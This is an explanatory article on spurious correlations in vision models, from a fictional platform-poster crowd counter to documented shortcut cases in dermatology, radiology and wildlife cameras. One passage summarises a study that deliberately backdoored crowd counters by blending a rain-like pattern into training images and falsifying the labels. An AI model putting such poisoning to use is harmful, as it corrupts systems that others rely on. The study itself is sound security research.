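# Spurious correlations in vision models: counting a crowd from a background poster

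## The poster story, where it comes from, and the basic terms

An image model is a computer program that takes in a picture and returns an answer about it, such as the name of an object or the number of people in view. Instead of writing the rule for answering themselves, its makers collect pictures, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that searches for a rule to fit. Sometimes the right answer is linked by accident to something else in the pictures, such as a shadow, a ruler or the use of a particular camera, and the procedure finds a rule that relies on it. This unintended link is called a spurious correlation. A model that depends on one can score very well until it is given pictures where the link no longer holds.

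A story about a railway platform illustrates the fault. A fixed camera faces the platform, and a large poster hangs on the far wall. The station wants a running head count, so staff count the people in a batch of photographs by hand, and engineers train a network on the photographs and counts. The network's counts are nearly right until the station puts up a different poster, and then they are wildly wrong. More people on the platform hide more of the poster from the camera, and the network had learned to estimate the count from how much of the poster was visible instead of counting the people.

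The story has no known source. No paper, incident report or named witness ties it to a particular station, so it is best read as a teaching story. *Understanding the impact of mistakes on background regions in crowd counting* describes a different background error, in which networks count people in empty regions that look like crowds, such as foliage, stones or logos.

An invented case has one advantage, which is that the numbers can be clean. Suppose the station has 1,000 photographs, all from the one camera, with between 0 and 80 people in each. Each person hides about 1 per cent of the poster. Then this rule gives the head count:

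people = 100 − (percentage of the poster in view)

With 30 people on the platform, 70 per cent of the poster is visible, so the rule gives 100 − 70 = 30. Some passengers stand behind others, so its count is off by about two people. Once a new poster replaces the old one, none of the old one is visible, and the rule gives 100 whether the platform has 30 people on it or none.

### Training, testing and four terms

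A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour at each point. A neural network turns that grid into an answer through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The multipliers, called weights, are adjustable, and a modern network has millions of them. They start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses.

Training goes photograph by photograph. Write x for a photograph, y for the count that staff made by hand, and f(x) for the network's answer. The procedure computes the squared error, (f(x) − y)², works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Then it takes the next photograph. If the engineers train on 800 of the 1,000 photographs, the quantity they are driving down is the average

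L = (1/800) × Σ (f(x) − y)²

where the sum runs over all 800. Heads appear nowhere in this formula, and neither do posters. A network that finds every passenger and misses by two people each time has L = 4. A network that reads the poster and misses by two people each time also has L = 4.

A low L does not show that the network will work on new photographs, because a network with millions of weights can memorise 800 photographs and their answers. The engineers therefore keep back the other 200 and try the finished network on those. This is called a held-out test, because it uses images set aside from the same collection as the training images. A network that had only memorised its training photographs would do badly on it. The poster network does well because the 200 photographs show the same wall and the same poster.

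A **cue** is any property of an image that a model can use to make its prediction. The visible share of the poster is one cue, and the heads are another.

The link between the poster and the head count is a **spurious correlation**, meaning that it holds in the collected data but need not hold elsewhere. A spurious correlation can still have a physical cause, and here the cause is that people block the camera's view of the poster. The link is unreliable because it also depends on this particular poster, this camera angle and a crowd that spreads along the platform. If 30 passengers gather at one end, clear of the poster, the whole poster is visible and the rule returns 0.

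A **shortcut** is a rule based on such a cue that a model has learned instead of the intended one. Here it is the subtraction from 100. Even when a collection of photographs contains the correlation, some networks trained on it may not learn the shortcut.

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. The new poster causes a shift, as would a nudged camera or a move to another station. A network that detects people should lose little accuracy when the poster changes.

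### Clever Hans

The most famous case of this pattern predates computers. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered sums by tapping a hoof. A commission of inquiry found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time and found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst worked out that questioners unknowingly bent forward a little to watch the hoof and straightened very slightly as the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping in response to that movement.

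The cue was the questioner's posture, which was correlated with the right answer as long as every questioner could do the sum. New sums didn't change that correlation, so von Osten could have asked Hans a thousand of them in good faith and become more convinced each time, much as the station would after testing on its 200 held-out photographs. Pfungst learned more because he kept the task the same and removed the suspected cue.

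### A clock in a novel

The poster story's nearest relative is fiction. The usual account of it comes from a reader's memory, so its details may be inaccurate. The reader posted it in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2017), a Hacker News thread about an essay of the same name. In this account, a network used live video from a subway station to control the ventilation. Individual passengers moved more or less at random, but overall traffic followed a timetable, and the network based its output on the hands of a clock visible in the video. One rush hour the clock stopped, and people began to suffocate. The commenter thought the story came from one of Peter Watts's "Rifters" novels, and another reader guessed it was the first, *Starfish* (1999).

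The main plot of *Starfish* involves the same fault on a larger scale. Governments put a "smart gel", a computer made of cultured nerve tissue, in charge of containing a deep-sea microbe that could displace all other life. The gel had previously guarded a computer network, where it destroyed complicated self-copying programs and let simple files through. From that work it learned a general preference for simple systems over complex ones. A psychologist uncovers this by asking whether it would rather play chess or checkers, and it chooses checkers without hesitation. The microbe is simpler than the biosphere, so the gel helps the microbe. Until then its overseers had no complaints about its work, and one of them protests afterwards, "We never taught it that".

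### The tank legend

Far more people know the story of the tanks. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published in 2008, US Army researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network also correctly sorted another 100 photographs that the researchers had kept out of training. The Pentagon then tested it on its own photographs and found that it did no better than chance. The researchers' photographs of tanks came from cloudy days and those without tanks from sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead. Yudkowsky said the story might or might not be true.

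The pseudonymous writer Gwern spent years looking for the tank story's original source. Gwern's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects the versions and concludes that the event probably never happened. An influential early printed version appeared in a 1992 article by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, long-standing critics of AI, who called it a legend. Hubert Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, from the same year, repeats the story in nearly the same words but without calling it a legend. In both, the tanks are in sunshine and the empty woods are under cloud, the reverse of Yudkowsky's version.

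There is little evidence of the story from before the 1990s beyond a question that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled asking from an audience. He wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a speaker explain how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim, but he did not claim that anyone ever checked this.

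Gwern thinks the talk was about the work of Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, who published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal's group at Philco-Ford had built a system in 1962–63 to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. This is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, it is evidence against the legend. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and the 1964 paper mentions no failure. The group also filtered its photographs to remove overall brightness and leave mainly edges, which would have removed the cue Fredkin had in mind. Shadows have edges too, so the filter does not rule out every version of the story, but the lighting looks much the same in all the photographs. Gwern found the paper's account of the filter hard to follow, and this part of the case is suggestive rather than decisive.

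On this reconstruction, somebody in the audience liked Fredkin's objection and repeated it, and the possible flaw became an actual one in the retelling. The people who could have answered the objection had their results locked away and soon moved to other work, so later tellers had to supply the details themselves. Some set the story in the 1980s and others in the Gulf War, and one man remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed, while Blay Whitby, in an introductory book on AI, blamed the angle of the shadows.

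It seems fair to say that the incident probably never happened. Citations for the story lead back only to Dreyfus or some other recent retelling. Contradictory details do not prove that nothing happened, and secrecy is a convenient explanation for missing paperwork, but after fifty years one would expect a declassified report or a named participant.

### Whether to teach with it

Gwern wants people to stop telling the tank story, even as a useful fib, arguing that discussion of AI already relies too heavily on fiction and that a myth doesn't show how common or serious the fault is. Engineers who build tools to detect the fault also need real failures to test them on. The story makes neural networks sound like toys that break in funny ways, so listeners may become complacent and assume that somebody will always notice. Gwern adds that failures of this kind are uncommon in practice.

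Several readers on Hacker News disagreed. One called the story a pithy example of bad data producing bad results, and thought that anyone who used it to judge what neural networks can do was at fault. Another valued it for raising the questions of what the classifier should learn, what the training pictures actually teach it, and how anyone would know the difference. A third had heard the story from a professor who believed it, and had believed it too until that day. This reader was happy to keep it as a parable if people stopped presenting it as true.

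That last position seems right for the poster story too. The defenders are right that the fault is real, and Gwern agrees, citing cases that include an insect classifier that relied on bubbles in the preserving alcohol. A made-up example can explain how the fault works, including the arithmetic, but it can't show how often the fault happens. The objection therefore still holds on frequency, whether or not the teller admits making the example up.

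Retellings may leave out an admission that a story is a legend or that an error was deliberate. Dreyfus used the word "legend" in an article but left it out of a book published the same year. More recently, researchers deliberately built a flawed classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, to see whether people could spot the problem. Gwern points out that by 2017 a writer was already retelling it as an honest mistake.

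## How crowd counters use the background

Whether a real crowd counter could learn to rely on a poster depends mostly on how its training photographs are labeled. The engineers in the story labeled each photograph with a single number. Other designs require a mark on every person, which makes them much less likely to rely on a poster.

### Boxes, totals and density maps

The most literal way to count a crowd is to detect each person in it. Annotators draw a box around every person in the training photographs, and the trained network returns boxes for a new photograph, each with a confidence score. The program discards boxes below a chosen score and counts the rest. How much of the poster is visible would help the network little, because that indicates only the total number of people, and the network has to put each box in the right place. Detection works poorly in dense crowds, where most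 people are partly hidden or only a few pixels tall.

Whole-image regression predicts a single count directly from the photograph or from a few measurements taken from it. Bai, Mao and Chan (2022), in a survey of crowd counting, rank it as the design that takes the least labeling work, since annotators supply only the total. They also list its lack of location information as a weakness. Without locations, the model can use any property of the image that rises or falls with the size of the crowd, so this design could learn to rely on the poster most easily.

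Density maps became the usual choice once deep networks arrived. Annotators put a dot on each head, and software replaces each dot with a small smooth bump whose values add up to one. The result is a map, the same size as the photograph, that gives people per pixel. Adding up the whole map gives the head count. The network learns to reproduce the map, and training drives down an error that compares the two maps pixel by pixel:

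error = Σ (predicted density − true density)²

A rough calculation shows why the poster is less useful when the label is a map of where people stand instead of a single total. Divide a photograph into 300 squares and suppose that 30 people stand in 30 different squares, so the true map has a 1 in those squares and a 0 in the other 270. A network that gets the total from the poster, but has no information about where anyone is standing, can do little better than spread the 30 people evenly, at 0.1 per square. Its squared error is 30 × 0.9² + 270 × 0.1² = 27. A blank map has an error of 30, so the exact total removes only a tenth of the error, whereas it would remove all of it if the label were a single number. A network that finds 28 of the heads and marks nothing else has an error of 2.

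Marking each head with a dot in the training photographs makes it harder for a network to learn to count from the poster, but doesn't rule it out. People block parts of the poster, so a density-map network could learn to place people wherever something covers it, and would then miscount when the poster changed. In *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (2022), Sun, Zhang and colleagues deliberately planted a background cue. They blended a pattern such as rain into a fifth of the training photographs and falsified the matching density maps. The resulting counters returned far too few or far too many people whenever the pattern appeared.

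### The early platform systems

The story's setting is realistic, because engineers were using neural networks to measure crowding on underground platforms by the late 1990s. They reduced each frame to a few measurements, rather than using the raw image, and trained a small network to estimate the crowd level from those measurements. The engineers therefore largely chose which cues the network could use.

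*A Fast Neural Learning Vision System for Crowd Estimation at Underground Stations* (Cho and Chow, 1999) describes a system that estimated crowd density on a platform from features of the video. Their related paper, *Industrial neural vision system for underground railway station platform surveillance*, reports an offline test of such a system on video from a Hong Kong platform. According to *Counting Pedestrians in Crowds Using Viewpoint Invariant Training* (Kong, Gray and Tao), one of the measurements in Cho's work was the total length of the edges in the image. This is a sensible measure of crowding because more people produce more outlines. There is no confirmation that the Hong Kong system also measured how much of the background was visible, so it would be wrong to present it as a real example of counting a crowd from a background poster.

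Lo and Velastín (2001) designed a system to warn staff of dangerous crowding and tested it on recorded video from London Bridge station. The system used background subtraction, comparing each new frame with a stored picture of the scene and keeping only the pixels that differed. A neural network then classified the result by level of congestion.

Background subtraction depends on knowing exactly what the background looks like. In *Evaluation of motion-based algorithms for automated crowd management*, Boghossian and Velastin (1999) described a system that divided the picture into small blocks, found the ones that no longer matched the background, and converted their number into a number of people. They had demonstrated it at Liverpool Street station in London in 1998. Because a frame has a fixed number of blocks, counting the covered ones is the same as counting the visible ones and subtracting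 from the total. Boghossian and Velastin were thus deliberately applying the poster rule to the whole scene. The London Bridge network started from the same kind of subtraction and probably used covered area too, though its published abstract does not list the measurements.

This is a good way to estimate a crowd while the scene stays fixed. The wall and the camera do not move, so a passenger at a given distance hides roughly the same amount of wall each time. The program doesn't need to recognise people, which mattered on the Pentium PC that Boghossian and Velastin used.

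The measure needs corrections. A distant passenger covers fewer blocks than a near one, so Boghossian and Velastin weighted each block by its vertical position in the picture. People also overlap. Kong and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who covers 100 pixels, while two walking together cover fewer than 200. They trained a network on hand-counted frames to learn this nonlinear relationship between pixels and people. They also adjusted their measurements for the camera's angle so that the counter could move to a new site with little setup, but their method still began with a new model of the background at each site.

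The stored background also has to be kept up to date. Lo and Velastín's system updated its background continually, and they added a filter because the brightness on the platforms varied widely. A new poster would register as extra people until the stored background was updated. The engineers in the story did not expect this, but engineers who had built the subtraction themselves would have.

### Counting people who are not there

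Density-map networks have no stored picture of the empty scene. They have to recognise heads in photographs of places that were not in their training data, and they often mistake scenery for heads. In *PCC Net* (2019), Junyu Gao, Qi Wang and Xuelong Li compared their own network with two earlier ones and found that the earlier ones tended to mistake trees and plants for crowds. The evidence is a few example pictures from the developers of the competing network.

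Davide Modolo and colleagues at Amazon measured the problem in 2021, in *Understanding the impact of mistakes on background regions in crowd counting*. They trained a density-map network separately on five collections of crowd images. In each test image, they drew a circle around every head, with a diameter twice the head's estimated width, and treated everything outside the circles as background. They measured the average counting error, ignoring whether the count was too high or too low, for the background, the circles and the whole image. They repeated the measurements after adding a second output to the network that masks out the background (described below).

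| Collection | Background error | Error in head circles | Whole-image error | Background error with mask | Whole-image error with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A (dense crowds) | 18.4 | 60.0 | 64.9 | 14.9 | 62.6 |
| ShanghaiTech B (street scenes) | 5.0 | 10.7 | 9.1 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| UCF-QNRF (varied, up to 12,000 people) | 42.0 | 94.1 | 95.1 | 31.9 | 86.3 |
| WorldExpo'10 (video frames) | 11.2 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
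| GCC (computer-generated) | 17.7 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 10.1 | 65.6 |

According to the paper, the background accounts for 18 to 49 per cent of the total error, depending on the dataset. The highest share is for WorldExpo'10. The paper gives the background error there as 10.2 in one place and 11.2 in another, but both figures are about half of the total.

The errors for the two regions add up to more than the error for the whole image: 15.7 versus 9.1 on the street scenes. The network tends to miss people in the crowd and count people who aren't there elsewhere, and these mistakes partly cancel. Suppose a photograph shows 100 people, and the network misses 10 of them and finds 8 in a hedge. Its count is 98, an error of only 2. Researchers had mostly reported the whole-image error, so they underestimated how many mistakes their counters made.

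Some of the background error comes from density predicted just outside the heads of real people. The circles cover little more than heads, so any density that spills onto a passenger's coat counts as background error. On the street scenes, an older version of the network had a background error of 24.2, compared with 5.0 for the newer one, although their whole-image errors were almost the same (9.6 and 9.1). Modolo and colleagues attribute the difference to the older version's blurrier density maps.

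Any person counted in an image with nobody in it is an error. On 1,468 such images, the network trained on UCF-QNRF counted an average of 8.4 people per image, and the one trained on WorldExpo'10 counted 45.1, or about 66,000 people in all. The street-scene network, which had done well on its own backgrounds, counted 18.5. Modolo and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the training backgrounds. The network trained on computer-generated crowds had the lowest average, 3.2, but a low count on empty scenes is not enough to show that a network counts well. This network also missed many real people, and its error in the head circles of ShanghaiTech A was 235, against 60 for the network trained on that collection.

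The mask is a small addition to the network, a second branch that predicts whether each pixel belongs to a head. The program multiplies the density map by that prediction, so density shrinks towards zero where the branch predicts background. Training the branch required no extra hand labelling, because the researchers made its targets from the existing dots and a head detector. Background error fell on all five collections, by 10 to 43 per cent, and whole-image error fell by up to 20 per cent. On the images without people, the street-scene network improved from 18.5 to 3.1, but the WorldExpo'10 network still counted 36 people per image.

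These are large errors, but mistaking foliage for heads is different from estimating the crowd's size from how much foliage is visible, so the 18 to 49 per cent figures are weak evidence of how often counters learn a rule like the poster's.

### Washington's platforms

More recently, in *Closed-Circuit Television Data as an Emergent Data Source in Urban Rail Platform*, Fiorista, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of counter on 43,232 images they collected from 18 cameras on seven Washington Metro platforms. The reference figures came from a program that estimates passengers' likely journeys from fare cards and train positions, rather than from hand counts. The researchers warn that this program is unreliable at busy transfer stations, so some of the disagreement between the camera counts and the reference figures comes from errors in the reference figures.

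The clearest background error came from APGCC, a network that marks the position of each head. It had been trained on the dense crowds of ShanghaiTech A, and the researchers used it without further training. It did reasonably well on side platforms, but on centre platforms it repeatedly mistook floor tiles and tracks for heads, and its estimates were worse than giving the average crowd size every time. Training on labelled heads had evidently not taught it to ignore a floor unlike those in its training photographs. The two general-purpose detectors instead undercounted dense crowds. One never found more than 96 people in an image, and the other never found more than 199.

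The design closest to the poster story was a classifier that assigned each whole image one of four crowd levels, from empty to high. Fiorista and colleagues trained a separate copy for each camera. It was right on 89 per cent of its training images but only 61 per cent of its test images, though it never confused an empty platform with a highly crowded one. If anything, the drop is evidence against a poster-like shortcut, because the test images came from the same cameras and a rule based on the wall or the floor would have carried over to them. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the network had fitted its training images too closely, and also mention the noisy labels. They did not test which parts of the image the classifier relied on.

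To compare the methods on equal terms, the researchers trained another model for each one to combine results from the cameras on a platform and correct for consistent over- or undercounting. The gaps were then modest, with an average error per train arrival of 64.7 people for APGCC, 63.1 for the better detector and 68.6 for the classifier. APGCC's improvement suggests that a correction can offset many of the false heads when the same tiles produce them every day, but this would work only as long as the floor and the camera stay the same.

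The best method, with an average error of 56.4, was a modern variant of the Liverpool Street approach. A network marks every pixel that belongs to a person, and a set of weights converts the marked area into a count. The weights are higher for the far end of the platform, where people look smaller, and for the areas near the train doors. Unlike background subtraction, this method recognises people directly, so a new poster should not register as a crowd. But the weights are specific to one camera and one view, so someone has to refit them if the station moves the camera. The researchers fitted weights only for cameras with at least 600 labelled images.

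## Documented cases of image models relying on the wrong cue

The best evidence that image models learn shortcuts comes from outside crowd counting, mostly from medicine and wildlife research. Its quality varies a lot. Some researchers altered the suspected cue, or its link to the label, and measured the effect, while other cases rest on one person's account of something that went wrong at work.

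### Rulers and ink on skin photographs

The best-known example is probably a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers. A team at Stanford trained a network on 129,000 images of harmless and cancerous skin lesions, and reported in 2017 that it performed as well as a group of dermatologists. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, told The Daily Beast that rulers appeared more often next to cancers because dermatologists tend to measure a lesion only when it worries them. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, and Novoa warned that any stray ruler could lead to a diagnosis of cancer.

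Novoa worked on the project, so there is little reason to doubt that this happened, but how much it mattered is unknown. The article gives no figures and doesn't explain how the team noticed the problem. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the published paper doesn't mention it.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues later tested the effect by superimposing scale bars, which serve the same purpose as a ruler, on close-up images of skin lesions. They measured a network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it correctly calls harmless rather than melanomas. With four of the bars, specificity was between 0 and 43.9 per cent.

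Adding a scale bar doesn't change the lesion, so the bar must have caused the extra false alarms. The network may have learned to associate scale bars with melanoma, or an unfamiliar object may have disrupted its predictions. Most of the errors were false melanoma classifications, which fits the first explanation better. The result is still only indirect evidence about the Stanford network.

Gentian violet, a purple surgical ink that doctors sometimes use to mark suspicious lesions, is a similar cue. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They compared its answers with and without the ink, using three sets of images that each showed 130 lesions, 107 of them harmless moles and 23 melanomas. The ink raised the network's melanoma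 scores and led it to classify more of the harmless moles as melanoma. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, linked these false alarms to the ink.

This is better evidence than the ruler story because it concerns a specific product and a measured change. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019) quotes Winkler's conclusion that the markings "significantly interfered" with the correct diagnosis of moles. But the comparison doesn't show that the training images contained too much ink, or that ink was more common on cancers in those images than in clinics.

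An early neural network may have classified sheet music by the notes in one corner of the page. In a talk recorded in 2011 and transcribed in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Marvin Minsky said a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron on pages of sheet music, and it had learned to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the pages and noticed that the notes in one bottom corner were enough to separate the two sets. One set had a single whole note there, and the other usually had four quarter notes. His friend checked and agreed. This account is more credible than Minsky's version of the tank legend because he said he had found the cue himself, but he named nobody and wasn't sure which corner it was.

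### Hospitals, scanners and fishing boats

The most thorough case involves chest X-rays. For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

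Their measure was AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | New images from the training hospitals | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
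| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

In all five comparisons, the networks did worse on images from hospitals outside their training data, and three of the drops were statistically significant. The other two drops occurred when networks trained at a single hospital were tested on images from Indiana.

The network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 only when Zech and colleagues mixed the two hospitals' images in one test. When they tested it on one hospital at a time, it scored 0.733 on NIH images and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images. Those scores are about the same as those of the networks trained on either hospital alone, so the additional training data doesn't seem to explain the 0.931.

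Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2 per cent) than in the NIH ones (1.2 per cent), so the hospital was itself a powerful cue. The researchers tried a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital, and it achieved an AUC of 0.861. A rough calculation explains this score. Mount Sinai supplied about 92 per cent of the pneumonia images in the mixed test and about 20 per cent of the others. If one image of each kind is drawn at random, the chance that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH is 0.92 × 0.80, or about 0.74, and the rule ranks such pairs correctly. In about a quarter of draws, both images are from the same hospital and the rule is right half the time, which adds about 0.12 and brings the total to 0.86.

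The pneumonia network could use this cue only if an X-ray reveals where it was taken. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6 per cent of Indiana ones. Heat maps showed that this network relied heavily on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But on average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough for it to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty, so covering the tokens would probably not have removed the cue.

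Restricting a model to one hospital would not necessarily stop it from relying on the wrong cue. At Mount Sinai, a network sorted 6,254 portable X-rays without error by whether they were taken on the wards or in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). The researchers realised only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that the emergency department's files had inverted colours.

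This shows that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a cue, and the gap between 0.931 and the single-hospital scores suggests that it did. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of them came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
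|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from its own hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it scored on its own hospitals' images, and with each of the four unequal sets, its score dropped significantly in Indiana. This is the strongest evidence among these cases because the researchers controlled the link between the cue and the label, and the scores changed with it.

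The harm to patients elsewhere is less certain than the inflated scores. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are imprecise, and the error ranges for the balanced set and the most skewed sets overlap. Some of the original drop between hospitals may also have other causes. Mount Sinai's patients were often too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled their images counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist called it only a possibility.

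*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) provides some later support involving a different cue, the direction from which the X-ray was taken. It describes a classifier trained to ignore that direction. This classifier did better than a standard one on images from an outside hospital, as one would expect if the standard one had relied on the direction.

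The fishing case is much less well documented. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, asked entrants to name the species of fish in photographs taken on boats. Gidi Shperber wrote in 2017 that a standard pretrained network solved the problem almost immediately, then failed on the contest's validation images. The species could be predicted from the boat. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gives the case one line and no scores. It also quotes Dan Piponi, who reported that a diagnostic network at his workplace had used annotations on X-rays to identify the hospital, which was informative because hospitals specialise in different injuries.

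A related problem may explain a notorious result from 2016. Wu and Zhang claimed that a network could pick out criminals from photographs of their faces. They described all the pictures as ID photographs, but later told critics that the criminals' photographs were government-issued, while most of the others were portraits made for the websites of estate agents, law firms and similar organisations. The network could have told the two sources apart without learning anything about criminality. Nobody seems to have shown that this happened, and the essay's author knew of no direct attempt to replicate the result.

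Differences in how people take photographs may still cause problems for image models. In June, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported on a skin-cancer system that did not become more accurate when it received clinical information along with the images. Its developers thought the likely explanation was that they had trained it on close-up photographs and tested it on more distant, cluttered ones. This distribution shift is a plausible explanation, but they had not tested it.

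### Insects photographed one box at a time

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has explained how his insect classifier came to rely on bubbles. The project covered 54 classes of insect, with specimens kept in vials and the vials in boxes sorted by class. Dietterich hired students to photograph the specimens in alcohol, and they worked through one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, so each class ended up with its own bubble pattern.

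The classifier performed surprisingly well, but a saliency map, a type of heat map, showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich knew the tank legend and was embarrassed to have made the same mistake. His advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had photographed the vials in a random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many classes and been of little use for telling them apart.

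*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes this account in full. The account is first-hand and specific about the cause, and Dietterich had no obvious reason to invent a story that reflects badly on him. But he gives no accuracy figures and doesn't mention checking the heat map by removing the bubbles.

### Wildlife cameras in new places

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Like the platform camera in the poster story, each one captures nearly the same background every time because it doesn't move. Each location also has its own mix of animals, so a classifier could learn that a particular rock or bush usually means a coyote.

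In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how well an animal classifier works at new locations. They chose 20 locations in the American Southwest with similar plants and animals, and trained the classifier on images from ten of them. They then tested it on images taken at those ten locations on different days and at nine new locations. It named the wrong animal in 19 per cent of images from the familiar locations and 41 per cent from the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so it probably does not explain the difference.

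Cropping the pictures to the animal, which should help if the background is to blame, reduced the errors to 8 per cent at familiar locations and 20 per cent at new ones. This cut the gap in percentage points by about half, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. A crop keeps a little of the background, along with the lighting, the camera angle and the look of that camera's images. It also makes the animal larger in the picture, which would help at any location.

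When the researchers trained on a quarter, half and then all of the cropped images from each location, accuracy at new locations rose only from 80.6 to 83.4 per cent.

Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which lost less accuracy in new places than the classifiers did. The detectors' average score fell from about 77 to 71 out of 100 on single pictures, and barely fell when the researchers used the most confident detection from each short burst of pictures. The reason may be the same as for crowd counters that draw boxes: the background can help a model guess the species, but it helps less with locating the animal.

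The experiment leaves little doubt that accuracy falls at new locations. It is weaker evidence that the classifier learned backgrounds in particular, because the researchers did not show it the same animals against different scenery. The paper comes close to such a test with three photographs of cows. A commercial image-recognition service correctly labelled a cow in a pasture, missed the cows on a beach, and offered only "mammal" for those in a third, unusual setting. But three pictures can only illustrate the problem, and these differ in more than the background.

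In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) added a small part to CLIP, a large pretrained model that matches images with text, and trained that part on African camera-trap images. The resulting model was 84.77 per cent accurate on images from Africa but 16.17 per cent accurate on the American images from Beery's dataset. Much of the drop could come from the animals, since Africa and America have different species. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) had already warned in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy can collapse in a new region because of unfamiliar species as well as unfamiliar backgrounds.

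*SatoyamaCT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,642 cropped images of animals from three parts of Japan. Wakayama was consistently the hardest region for models, with a gap of 16 to 27 percentage points. The gap persisted across four pretrained networks and several training methods designed to reduce such gaps. Poor labels are an unlikely cause, since wildlife experts checked every label and two annotators largely agreed on the species.

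However, the Japanese regions differed in recording method as well as scenery. The images from Mie were photographs, while those from Wakayama and Shizuoka came from video. Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of region and recording method. Their result is good evidence that the problem has persisted through several improvements in image models, but it doesn't show which cue the models relied on.

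### Shadow and time of day

None of the models in these cases relied on shadow or time of day. The famous examples that did are versions of the tank legend, including one in which an army photographed its tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch. Overall brightness may be a less likely shortcut now than in the 1960s, because engineers commonly standardise image brightness or vary it at random during training, but neither step removes shadow direction as a cue.

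A model could learn such a shortcut from the images that Inoshita and colleagues collected. About three-quarters are black-and-white infrared pictures, nearly all presumably taken at night. The Japanese hare appears only in the infrared pictures, so a model could learn that an animal in a colour picture is never a hare. The researchers did not report that any model had learned this. Season can also matter. Beery and colleagues found that when they trained on images from before a certain date and tested on later ones, changes in vegetation and in the mix of animals made the test harder, so they used alternate days for training and testing.

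### When an informative cue is still the wrong one

Hares are nocturnal, so their correlation with infrared pictures has a good explanation. The correlations involving rulers and surgical ink do too, and people disagree about whether to call any of them spurious.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues for leaving ink marks in images of skin lesions. Doctors mark lesions that concern them, so the ink carries information about the lesion, and a network that uses it may diagnose real patients more accurately. Marked lesions already appear in both image collections and clinics, and dermatologists are unlikely to stop measuring the lesions that worry them. On this view, the experiment with and without ink shows only that the network responds to ink, and the proper test would be to use the network in several hospitals and follow every patient until the diagnosis is certain.

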